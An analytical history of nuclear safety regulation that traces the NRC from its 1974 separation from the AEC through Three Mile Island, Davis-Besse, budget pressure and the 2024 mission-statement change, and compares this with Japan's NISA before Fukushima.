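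ERDA also kept a double mandate over its own sites. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 1977 that ERDA was responsible for guarding nuclear material at its facilities and the NRC only at commercial ones. The Act let the NRC license certain ERDA demonstration reactors and waste stores, but not the weapons plants, where strategic pressure was strongest. Those plants passed with ERDA into the DOE in 1977. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the legacy of weapons development, from maintaining the stockpile to cleaning up old sites, has taken more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years.

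### What did not change

The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licences, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still set its safety standard. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. According to Walker, the important change was that the NRC made the final decisions on safety, so people developing reactors could no longer easily override it. But the same engineers were reviewing the same designs by the same methods, and they had to work quickly. The AEC had expected the number of reactors in the country to grow from 43 to 1,000 by 2000.

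At first the agency also answered to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had pressed the AEC to build reactors faster in the 1950s. According to a history quoted on the blog Atomic Insights, reformers had to "disarm" the committee before they could set up ERDA properly, because it had often obstructed changes that might slow atomic development. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among others. This was arguably as important as the 1974 Act, because the regulator no longer had a single overseer with a large stake in the technology, though it now had several committees to satisfy.

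### The first four years

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two affected reactors. Plants have duplicate safety systems so that one can fail without causing an accident, but this fire threatened several at once. The AEC had approved the design, so the NRC is better judged by its response than by the fire. It wrote new fire protection rules, but the main binding regulation did not come until 1980.

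The NRC showed more independence over the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned in 1972 to estimate how likely a severe accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work and published the final version in October 1975. Its executive summary concluded that the risk from nuclear power was very small compared with the risk from fires, dam failures, air crashes and earthquakes. Critics inside and outside the agency argued that the study had missed some routes to an accident and that its data did not support the summary. In January 1979 the commissioners publicly withdrew their full endorsement of the summary, even though its conclusion helped the industry. The AEC, by contrast, had kept its unwelcome accident estimates private in 1965.

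In early 1976 Robert Pollard, who managed licence reviews at the NRC, resigned and said publicly that the agency was letting plants run with serious safety problems unsolved. Around the same time three engineering managers at General Electric, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, left the company because they had come to think nuclear power was unsafe. Bridenbaugh had been studying whether the containment of some General Electric reactors could withstand the forces of a major pipe break. The NRC allowed those plants to keep running while their owners studied and strengthened the containments, work that continued into the 1980s. Four resignations are too few to show what most engineers thought, and the agency disputed that the problems justified closing plants. Pollard's main complaint, that the NRC licensed plants with safety questions still open, appeared again in an official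 inquiry three years later.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the signs and cut its flow to a trickle. For hours they did not realise that the reactor was losing water, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and one estimate put the release of radioactive iodine-131 at 14 or 15 curies, out of 66 million in the reactor.

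The AEC's emergency cooling hearings had dealt with large pipe breaks. This accident began with a small fault that people made worse, a kind of accident that neither the AEC nor the NRC had studied much.

President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, to find out what had gone wrong. In the overview of its report, the commission wrote that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It also quoted a serving NRC commissioner, who thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission found the NRC so occupied with licensing that it had neglected safety as a whole.

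Several of the habits they described had begun at the AEC. When a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the ACRS asked for more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Unit 2 began commercial operation. Staff called this a generic issue and licensed the plant two years later with the issue still open. The full safety review came only at the operating licence stage, when the owner had already spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought this could make staff reluctant to order major changes. Justice Douglas had given the same warning about the Fermi reactor in 1961.

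Other findings concerned how the NRC chose what to examine. It strictly reviewed only equipment labelled "safety-related", and the utility initially decided what to label. The relief valve that stuck open was not labelled because a second valve could block the line behind it, and the second valve was not labelled because the relief valve was in front of it. As early as 1975, NRC staff had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents, but opposition from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, delayed the requirement. On the day of the accident, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the confusion.

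The NRC had a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also shut off emergency cooling during an incident. In its published description, the NRC filed the event under "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to get his office to take up the problem, then went directly to two commissioners. They thought it worth pursuing, but they met with him only a week before the accident.

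Promotional attitudes explain only part of this. The NRC's offices rarely shared information, and its inspection manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do. To protect their impartiality as judges, the commissioners had strictly limited their own discussions with staff about licensing cases, which helped to isolate them from the agency's work. Any large agency could have these faults, even one that had never promoted its industry. The NRC's own investigators argued that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures, though Kemeny's commission found those procedures inconsistent and misleading. The influence of promotion shows most clearly in the delayed instruments and the reluctance to apply new standards to old plants, because both saved the industry money.

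### What the Kemeny Commission wanted and what changed

The Kemeny commission concluded that the NRC, with its present organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. Under *Commission Recommendations*, it proposed replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC. The administrator would serve a long term, but the president could remove him at will, which would have made the regulator more dependent on the White House. The commission evidently worried more that nobody was running the agency than that a president might pressure it.

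It also proposed:

- a law making safety the agency's primary mission, and a review to remove duties that had nothing to do with safety
- a presumption in favour of any safety improvement whose costs did not clearly outweigh it
- deadlines for solving generic problems
- an outside committee of up to 15 people to report on the agency and the industry at least once a year
- a larger staff for the ACRS, with rights to take part in hearings and to start the process of writing a rule.

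The ACRS would no longer have had to review every application and would have chosen which ones to review. The rule the NRC published in November 2026 also cuts the committee's reviews, but under it the NRC sets the limits.

At a joint congressional hearing on the report, the opening statement called it "a striking indictment" of the institutions involved, but neither Congress nor Carter adopted the single administrator. Carter replaced the chairman, and a 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chairman more power over management and emergencies while keeping the five commissioners. Peter Bradford, a commissioner at the time of the accident, later divided nuclear regulation into the periods before and after Three Mile Island, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

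The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It set new requirements for training and testing operators, limited their overtime, placed at least two resident inspectors at every site, and created an office to look for patterns in reports from running plants. It also required every utility to have an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles. Some of these rules hurt the industry. New York State officials refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which the NRC had licensed to run at low power, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it.

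But the agency also resumed licensing. In August 1980 it issued its first full-power licence since the accident, and over the next nine years it issued more than forty others. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues argue in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the NRC, that public confidence and the agency's independence have been essential to sustained nuclear growth. The licences of the 1980s give this some support, though utilities had ordered those plants before the accident and placed no new orders for years after it.

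### How long the separation took to work

Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, when the NRC and the DOE survived efforts to dismantle them. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on abolishing the DOE, and as president he proposed to move most of its work to the Department of Commerce, but Congress did not agree. Neither his plan nor Kemeny's would have put promotion and civilian safety regulation back in one agency, and the argument by then was about who should run each.

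The NRC was slowest to change on the unsolved problems it had inherited. The Kemeny Commission's example was the anticipated transient without scram, in which a reactor fails to shut down automatically when something else goes wrong. The AEC had known about this problem, but the NRC adopted a rule on it only in 1984, a year after the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey. In a review ten years after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC reported substantial changes in its own practices and in the industry's. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, was much harsher in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996). It described decades of delay over generic safety issues and wrote that many observers thought the industry had captured the NRC. Both accounts come from interested parties, and both can be partly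 true. The agency had become much better at overseeing how people ran plants, but old design questions remained open.

The NRC could not settle those questions just by becoming independent. They concerned existing plants, and each change meant ordering an owner to spend money on a reactor the government had approved. Most of the reactors the NRC licensed in the 1980s had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s. The 1974 Act took effect in about three months, but the NRC was still dealing with AEC-era designs more than twenty years later.

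## Pressure through budgets, costs to the operator and the mission statement

The 1974 Act relieved the civilian regulator of its duty to promote nuclear power. But the NRC still needed money from Congress every year, and its orders could cost a plant's owner millions of dollars. From the late 1990s, people who wanted lighter regulation used both the agency's budget and the cost of its orders to press for it. In 2024 Congress went further and required the agency to change its mission statement.

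### Who pays for the NRC

Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, and the NRC collects most of the money from the companies it regulates. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires it to recover about 100 percent of its budget, as far as practicable, excluding certain activities such as some security and international work. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the budget was $971.5 million and the exclusions came to $152.6 million. After small billing adjustments, the NRC had to collect $818.8 million.

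The NRC expected to get $188.2 million of this by billing companies for specific work done for them, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The hourly rate is $337, which is the cost of staff, support and overheads, $788.9 million, divided by the 2.34 million hours that staff spend directly on the agency's main work. Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 an hour, because the ADVANCE Act of 2024 took most of the overheads out of their rate. If reviewers spent 1,000 hours on a doubtful point in an advanced design, the applicant would owe $154,000. The NRC has now capped some of these bills to enforce the deadlines in Executive Order 14300.

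Annual fees cover the rest of the budget. In fiscal 2026 the fee is $5.554 million for each of the 95 reactors in the operating class. The class has one more reactor than the year before because the Palisades plant in Michigan rejoined it.

This arrangement gives the companies less direct power than it might seem to. They cannot withhold the fees, and the NRC cannot charge them more in order to spend beyond what Congress allows. The agency also has little financial reason to keep a bad plant open. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the annual fee for each of the others would rise by only about $60,000.

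The industry exerts its influence through Congress. Companies whose fees pay for the inspectors can complain as customers, and they have long objected to paying for work that does not benefit them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself has supported paying for part of its budget without fees, on grounds of fairness. Fee funding also makes budget cuts politically easy. When Congress reduces a fee-funded agency's budget, most of the savings go to the regulated companies and little to taxpayers.

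Congress can also use the budget to expand the parts of the agency it likes. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a group that favours NRC reform, reports that Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s to handle an expected wave of reactor applications, most of which never came.

### Senator Domenici's threat

In 1998 Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, chaired the Senate subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget. According to *Senator Strangelove*, a hostile 1999 profile in Mother Jones, he thought the agency's regulations were too strict and threatened to cut its budget by $90 million, nearly a fifth of what the NRC requested for fiscal 2000. His chief of staff, Steve Bell, told the magazine that Domenici was dedicated to "rekindling a national debate on nuclear power" and described a wider effort to make nuclear technology acceptable, which makes the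 budget threat a case of promotional pressure on the regulator.

Shirley Ann Jackson, the NRC's chairman, responded publicly on 3 June, the day before the full Appropriations Committee took up the proposal. In her *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), she said the agency would lose over 700 of its 2,934 staff. More than 500 of them oversaw power plants, nearly 40 percent of the people who worked on reactor safety. The subcommittee had compared the NRC's staffing with that of the French and Japanese programmes combined. Jackson replied that France had a single national utility with three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs, and that French regulators kept no resident inspectors at plants. She also said that many of the subcommittee's criticisms were old industry complaints, but promised to examine them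 constructively.

Congress did not impose cuts on that scale. In February 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to have about 2,835 staff by the end of the fiscal year and requested 2,810 staff and $471.4 million for the next. It was reducing its staff through buyouts, early retirements and unfilled vacancies. Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, urged senators to authorise the commission's budget one year at a time while reform was under way, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. He said that competition in electricity markets would not permit reform to continue at its "halting pace".

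The NRC changed quickly. By July 1999 Dicus (1999), one of its commissioners, listed faster hearings on licence renewals, consolidated offices, and a budget tied to performance goals. The reform centred on risk-informed regulation, in which the regulator uses estimates of how likely each failure is to lead to an accident and concentrates on the failures that matter most. In 2000 this approach became the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC gives every plant a basic set of inspections, grades the findings by their effect on the risk of core damage, and gives more attention to plants with worse results.

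In March 1998, more than two months before Domenici's threat, the NRC's *Fiscal Year 1999 Authorization for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) already described steps to make reactor regulation more risk-informed, so the idea did not originate with him. His threat more likely determined how quickly the agency moved, and it also showed the staff what kind of result Congress wanted.

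The reform may well have improved oversight. The Energy Innovation Reform Project argues that the older approach's emphasis on detailed rules drew attention away from significant safety problems. Three Mile Island supports this, since the NRC had hardly examined the valve that stuck open there. A system that ranked equipment by risk would have been more likely to catch the problem.

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists took a much darker view. San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), a campaign page, quotes him calling 4 June 1998 the day the NRC "even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator". He also described the threat as a 40 percent budget cut, apparently confusing the budget with Jackson's figure for reactor-safety staff. His charge is hard to test by counting staff or rules, because it concerns how willing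 regulators were to confront a company. A 2001 decision in Ohio gives better evidence.

### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

The Davis-Besse plant, on Lake Erie, belonged to FirstEnergy. The top of its reactor vessel was a removable steel cap, or head, about six inches thick and lined with thin stainless steel. Tubes called nozzles passed through the head to guide the control rods. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the reactor but eats away ordinary steel, so the water had to be kept from leaking.

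In early 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles in the reactor vessel heads. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure could force the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of all 69 pressurized-water reactors in the country. It advised the most vulnerable plants to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait.

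By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of 12 high-risk plants without an acceptable inspection date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. According to a later account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, the company told the staff about the cost of an extra shutdown, the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, the shortage of specialised inspection crews, and the radiation dose to workers. The staff were not persuaded, because all six of the other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracks and they thought it more than reasonably likely that Davis-Besse did too.

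On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to close the plant by the end of the year. He wrote in the covering memorandum that "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured" without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

About six days later a senior manager, on the director's instructions, telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest it could get new fuel. Until then it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F, keep more backup equipment available, and assign an extra operator.

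On 28 November, 12 to 16 staff met for several hours to consider this. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people chose the order. The manager in charge then called a second vote, this time on whether anyone expected a nozzle to fly out, or another serious event, before 16 February, and everyone agreed this was unlikely. The director asked the three dissenters whether they wanted to file a formal disagreement, and they said they did not feel strongly enough. Two days later staff told the commissioners' assistants that four of the agency's five principles for risk-informed decisions were not explicitly met, but that the plant could run safely until February.

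The test under the Atomic Energy Act is whether the NRC has reasonable assurance that the public is protected, and according to the draft order, it did not. In the second vote, the staff applied an easier test and agreed that an accident in the next eleven weeks was improbable.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through. During repairs, workers found a hole in the head beside one of the nozzles. Leaking acid had dissolved the full six-inch thickness of steel over an area about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the water. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the lining was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge, with signs of cracking. The plant stayed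 closed for two years.

### The weight of the operator's costs

Bell reported on 30 December 2002 that the decision to let Davis-Besse run past the deadline "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He found that the staff had acted in keeping with an NRC performance goal, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, and he did not accuse them of breaking the agency's rules. The director told him that safety always came first, but that where the staff could make a cheaper decision and still maintain safety, "we should take that business case into consideration".

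Bell also found that many staff were unwilling to act without proof that Davis-Besse was leaking, though the regulations let them act when they lacked reasonable assurance. Some worried about having to defend an order in litigation. The company's president told Bell that a telephone call would have been enough, without an order, because he had promised the director that he would close the plant before the end of the year if the staff remained unconvinced.

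The five commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the chairman, wrote that one of Bell's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the agency considered burden only after it was satisfied about safety, and that the experts had agreed unanimously that the short delay raised no significant concern. The bulletin, he wrote, had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He added that the inspection showed the staff had predicted the cracking correctly, and that blaming them for corrosion nobody at headquarters had known about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". The NRC had taken a year to document its reasons, and the commissioners conceded only that the staff should have done so sooner and settled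 the details of FirstEnergy's promises.

Meserve was right about hindsight. The acid had been corroding the metal for years, so an inspection six weeks earlier would have found much the same hole. But his reply cited the unanimous second vote and left out the divided first one. It also did not explain how the staff went from "cannot be assured" to satisfied in under two weeks, with so little written analysis of what the company's measures would achieve. Some NRC managers told Bell they doubted that the lower temperature and earlier date had any significant value.

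The GAO, which used three nuclear engineering professors as consultants, concluded in 2004 that the decision process "lacks credibility". It found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet still above the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC staff had kept so few records that the GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. The GAO also found that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably spreading, and so had sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. Inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the head and clogged air monitors without recognising what they meant. Part of that period came before the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000, so that reform cannot be the only cause. But any system that concentrates inspectors on weak plants can miss serious problems if it misjudges which plants are weak.

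Davis-Besse also shows how a cost argument can get around the 1987 ruling that kept costs out of adequate protection. FirstEnergy asked for more time, not a lower standard, and the staff had no precise technical reason for their 31 December deadline. They had chosen it partly to spare the owners expense, and the commissioners' assistants asked why 5 January would be any more dangerous. Electricity deregulation had increased the company's financial risk, because shareholders now bore more of the cost of a shutdown that a utility could once have passed on to its customers.

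### The 2024 mission statement

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act on 9 July 2024. Section 501(a) gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement to specify that it would regulate in a manner that "is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of radioactive materials, the deployment of nuclear energy, or their benefits to society.

The NRC (2025) announced its new statement on 24 January 2025. World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compared it with the old one. The main differences are these:

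| | Old statement | New statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the NRC does | It "licenses and regulates" the civilian use of radioactive materials | It "protects public health and safety" and "advances the nation's common defense and security" |
| The means or standard | "Reasonable assurance of adequate protection" | "Enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies and materials |
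| Efficiency | No reference to it | "Efficient and reliable licensing, oversight, and regulation" |
| The environment | Something to protect | Benefits, along with society, from the NRC's work |

The commissioners went further than Congress had required. The Act told them not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, which restrains the regulator, but they wrote that the agency works by "enabling" the deployment of nuclear power, which sounds more like a task. An earlier draft stayed closer to the Act and kept the phrase about adequate protection. Devanney, a critic who thinks the agency is too strict, quotes that draft in the blog post *The NRC's Mission Statement* and complains that the NRC's lawyers had ruled out weighing the benefits of nuclear power as "promotional".

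This wording gives some support to the view that the Act restores a double mandate, because a duty to enable deployment is close to the AEC's old duty to encourage it. Some supporters of nuclear power also think the change is about more than speed. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* states that the Act's purpose is to advance the benefits of nuclear energy. In *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083*, Marzano (2025) linked the change to re-establishing American leadership in the field, which is a strategic aim. The American Nuclear Society's *"The time is now" to advance US nuclear* reported that a Westinghouse executive at an NRC hearing welcomed the goal of "enabling, rather than encumbering" nuclear power.

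The argument that the Act requires only efficiency rests on the law. Adequate protection is still the legal standard for a licence, and a mission statement cannot override it. The NRC, unlike the AEC, has no duty to fund reactors or recruit companies. Congress forbade only *unnecessary* limits, which few people would defend. The NRC at first took this view, saying that "efficiency" in the Act meant the same as in the principles of good regulation it had adopted in 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026). The article questions this, because the NRC had no legal obligation to be efficient in 1991.

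The Act does not create a double mandate as defined here, because no one at the NRC is accountable for how many reactors companies build. But it does change what staff can expect to be criticized for. The central question at Davis-Besse was whether a safety measure was an "unnecessary" burden, and the staff had to answer it before they knew the condition of the vessel. A company can show the cost of a delay within days, while the harm from a missed inspection may stay hidden for years. That early evidence gives companies a stronger claim when a statute, and not just a list of performance goals, requires the NRC to avoid unnecessary limits.

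A central aim of Executive Order 14300 is to make the NRC work in line with its revised mission by avoiding unnecessary barriers to new reactors, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC has since reported on the Act and the order together, and describes its response to both as "essential agencywide cultural reform".

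## Japan's regulator inside the promoting ministry, and its replacement

While Congress was pressing the NRC over its budget, Japan was setting up a regulator much closer to the promoters of nuclear power. NISA opened in January 2001 within METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, whose job was to keep the country supplied with energy. Japan has hardly any oil or gas, so its governments had treated nuclear power as a matter of national security since the oil crises of the 1970s. METI's predecessor had licensed commercial reactors before 2001. The reform gave the regulators a new name and a larger organisation, but their minister still had to promote the plants they inspected.

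The government could nevertheless claim to have separated regulation from promotion, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), sat in the Cabinet Office, wrote the guides that reviewers used, and checked NISA's licensing reviews. It could advise but not license or inspect. In 2007 a team of foreign regulators, sent by the IAEA at Japan's invitation, concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency. On that point the team suggested only that the law reflect this more clearly.

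### How the ministry and the industry reached the regulator

Japanese ministries usually move career officials to a new post every two or three years. An official could license reactors at NISA, move to the energy agency to plan more, and then return. Officials therefore had a reason not to annoy future colleagues, and few stayed long enough to become expert in reactor safety. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA in March 2011, had studied economics. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations reported in the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that, on the day of the accident, he and his officials could not adequately answer Prime Minister Naoto Kan's questions about the reactors or the relevant law.

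Retired officials also joined the companies, a custom the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In May 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had taken senior or advisory posts at 12 power companies over 50 years. That is little more than one a year, but the posts were attractive. Toru Ishida, who ran the energy agency until August 2010, became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, in January 2011 and resigned after the accident.

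The companies also had most of the engineers. They coordinated their position on new rules through the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Their influence on technical standards is clearest in the method Japan used to predict tsunamis at nuclear plants, which a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. The power companies paid for the research, and their employees and those of their research institute held about half the committee's seats.

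Some NISA officials went further and helped promote nuclear power. In 2011 it emerged that they had asked utilities to send supporters to speak in favour of plutonium fuel at public meetings about its use. A METI-appointed panel confirmed this.

### The 1993 decision on loss of power

A reactor that has shut down still needs electricity to pump cooling water. Plants draw this power from the grid and keep diesel generators as a backup. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout and depends on batteries and steam-driven pumps. In 1990 the NSC issued a design guide that required plants to withstand only a short blackout, which in practice meant 30 minutes. Designers did not need to consider a long one, because they could expect the power lines or generators to be repaired.

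An NSC working group reconsidered the rule between 1991 and 1993. A stricter US rule, adopted in 1988, required each plant to show that it could cope for a set period, typically four or eight hours. In October 1992 the NSC's side asked the utilities to draft reasons why 30 minutes would still be acceptable. TEPCO supplied a text, and the group's 1993 report left the rule unchanged. The NSC did not publish the report until July 2011.

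The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), which Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up after the accident, treated this exchange as evidence of collusion. Its English summary, as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, attributes the request for an "appropriate rationale" to NISA, but NISA did not exist in 1993. The request came from the NSC, which was outside METI and was supposed to provide the independent check. Being outside the promoting ministry therefore did not prevent this episode. The NSC relied on the companies for its technical reasoning, as NISA later did.

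The regulators had two more chances to reconsider the blackout rule. In March 2001 a plant in Taiwan lost all its AC power because a fault damaged the switchboards that distribute it. When NSC members asked about the event, a NISA official replied that Japanese reactors could last five to eight hours without AC power and that grid failures in Japan usually lasted about 30 minutes, and the discussion ended. In July 2007 an earthquake started a transformer fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which showed that an earthquake could disable power equipment built to a lower standard than the reactor it served. TEPCO bought fire engines and built earthquake-resistant emergency centres at its plants, which proved very useful in 2011, but the blackout rule did not change.

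Workers at Fukushima Daiichi needed about nine days to restore outside power to the first of the damaged units, and the flood had also ruined most of the batteries. An eight-hour rule would not have covered this. The closer American precedent was the measures the NRC ordered after the attacks of September 2001, so that plants could cool their reactors after losing large areas to fire or explosion. NAIIC criticised NISA for not requiring them in Japan. In its report on the accident, TEPCO complained that NISA had never told it about them and argued that knowing might have helped stop the accident from developing.

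### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric wrote to the ministry that TEPCO had hidden cracks in them. Officials took two years to establish the facts, and while investigating they gave TEPCO material that identified him. On 29 August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsified or concealed records at three plants. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

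TEPCO's own inquiry found that staff avoided reporting faults mainly because of schedule pressure. Maintenance workers believed their most important duty was to keep their equipment generating. Demand for electricity was very high in the early 1990s, and finishing inspections before summer became an overriding goal. The rules also did not make clear which faults the company had to report. This is a company's explanation of its own misconduct, but it fits the law of the time, which set no standard for how much wear was acceptable in an operating reactor, so a worker who reported even a harmless crack risked a long shutdown.

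The government then brought the companies' own inspections under the law, created a technical support body for NISA in 2003, and let reactors run with small cracks that engineers had judged harmless. The last change was sensible, though the industry also wanted it. NISA treated an informant badly and moved slowly in this affair, but it then exposed misconduct at the country's largest utility and accepted a shutdown that threatened Tokyo's power supply.

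### The seismic checks and the tsunami estimates

In September 2006 the NSC published new earthquake guidelines for new plants, which also told designers to allow for very rare tsunamis. NISA had no clear legal power to make old plants comply, so it asked their owners to check them against the guidelines. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NISA wanted the results by 2009, but TEPCO submitted only incomplete interim reports and decided internally to take until 2016. By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of the strengthening work on units 1 to 3, the three that later melted down. According to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* (2012), NAIIC found that the regulators knew the plants needed this work but left it to the operators to act "autonomously".

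The same check included the tsunami estimates. The ground at units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at 4 metres.

| Date | Basis | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The original licence, from a wave in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| March 2008 | The government's 2002 earthquake forecast | Up to 15.7 m |
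| Late 2008 | Research on a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |
| 2009 | The civil engineers' method, with new data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Flooding observed around units 1 to 4 | 11.5 to 15.5 m |

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters judged that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. The next month NISA asked TEPCO to calculate how such an earthquake would affect the plant. A TEPCO engineer wrote afterwards that he had resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA dropped the request.

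A TEPCO subsidiary finally calculated the tsunami height in 2008 and got 15.7 metres. In July of that year Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the company's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before TEPCO built anything. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist on NISA's advisory panel, asked why TEPCO's interim report ignored the tsunami of 869. NISA replied that the final report would deal with it. TEPCO told NISA about a 9-metre estimate that September, but did not hand over the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

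NISA knew of the danger even without that figure. In 2006 it had taken part in a study with the utilities which found that a 14-metre wave could cut off all power at unit 5. Its officials left TEPCO to judge how likely such a wave was, even though TEPCO would have had to pay for a sea wall.

### What the two inquiries found

The Diet set up NAIIC partly because the opposition did not trust an inquiry by Kan's own cabinet. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which had governed for most of the previous 50 years, feared that the government's committee would blame it. Lukner and Sakaki (2013), in *Lessons From Fukushima*, compared these two inquiries with two others, one by TEPCO and one by a private foundation. The main differences between the official ones are these:

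| | Government committee | NAIIC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12, whom the prime minister chose | 10, whom a panel of Diet members chose |
| Power to obtain evidence | None of its own | Could ask the Diet to use its investigative powers |
| Hearings | Closed | Mostly public |
| Interviews | 772 people | Nearly 1,200 people, and a survey of over 10,000 residents and workers |
| Immediate cause | The tsunami | The tsunami, with possible earthquake damage at unit 1 |
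| Judgement on the regulators | Badly prepared, and short of staff and skills | Captured by the industry |

Both investigations found that TEPCO and NISA had not prepared for a severe accident and that Japan had fallen behind international standards. The Investigation Committee described a "myth of safety", the belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. It found that the country's emergency measures covered only failures that began inside a plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. It attributed this gap to the work created by seismic checks and the lack of an established method for estimating risks from external hazards other than earthquakes. It also found that NISA had too few people to keep up with foreign regulators. It did not explain where the myth had come from. According to the *Introduction* to its final report, the committee considered forming a separate team on legal regulation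 but decided that its other teams had covered the subject.

NAIIC attributed the same failings to the interests of regulators and the industry. The commissioners called the accident "manmade" and wrote that regulators and operators had put their organisations ahead of public safety and had decided to keep the reactors running. They also wrote that the power companies' federation had lobbied to avoid, weaken or postpone new rules. Their account differed partly because they had access to more evidence, including papers about the blackout rule that they used their legal right to demand after NISA had ignored several requests.

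A regulator may ask a company to draft the regulator's reasons because it is reluctant to confront the industry, or because it has too few experts to write them itself. Other episodes are harder to explain by a lack of staff. In 2006 the NSC wanted to adopt an international standard for evacuating people close to a plant early in an accident. Kenkichi Hirose, then head of NISA, told NSC members not to "wake a sleeping child", meaning that the change would alarm the public. The standard did not go into the guide. In February 2009 another ministry recommended air filters for the centres from which officials would manage an accident. NISA took no concrete steps to install them, and in 2011 staff had to abandon the centre near Fukushima Daiichi.

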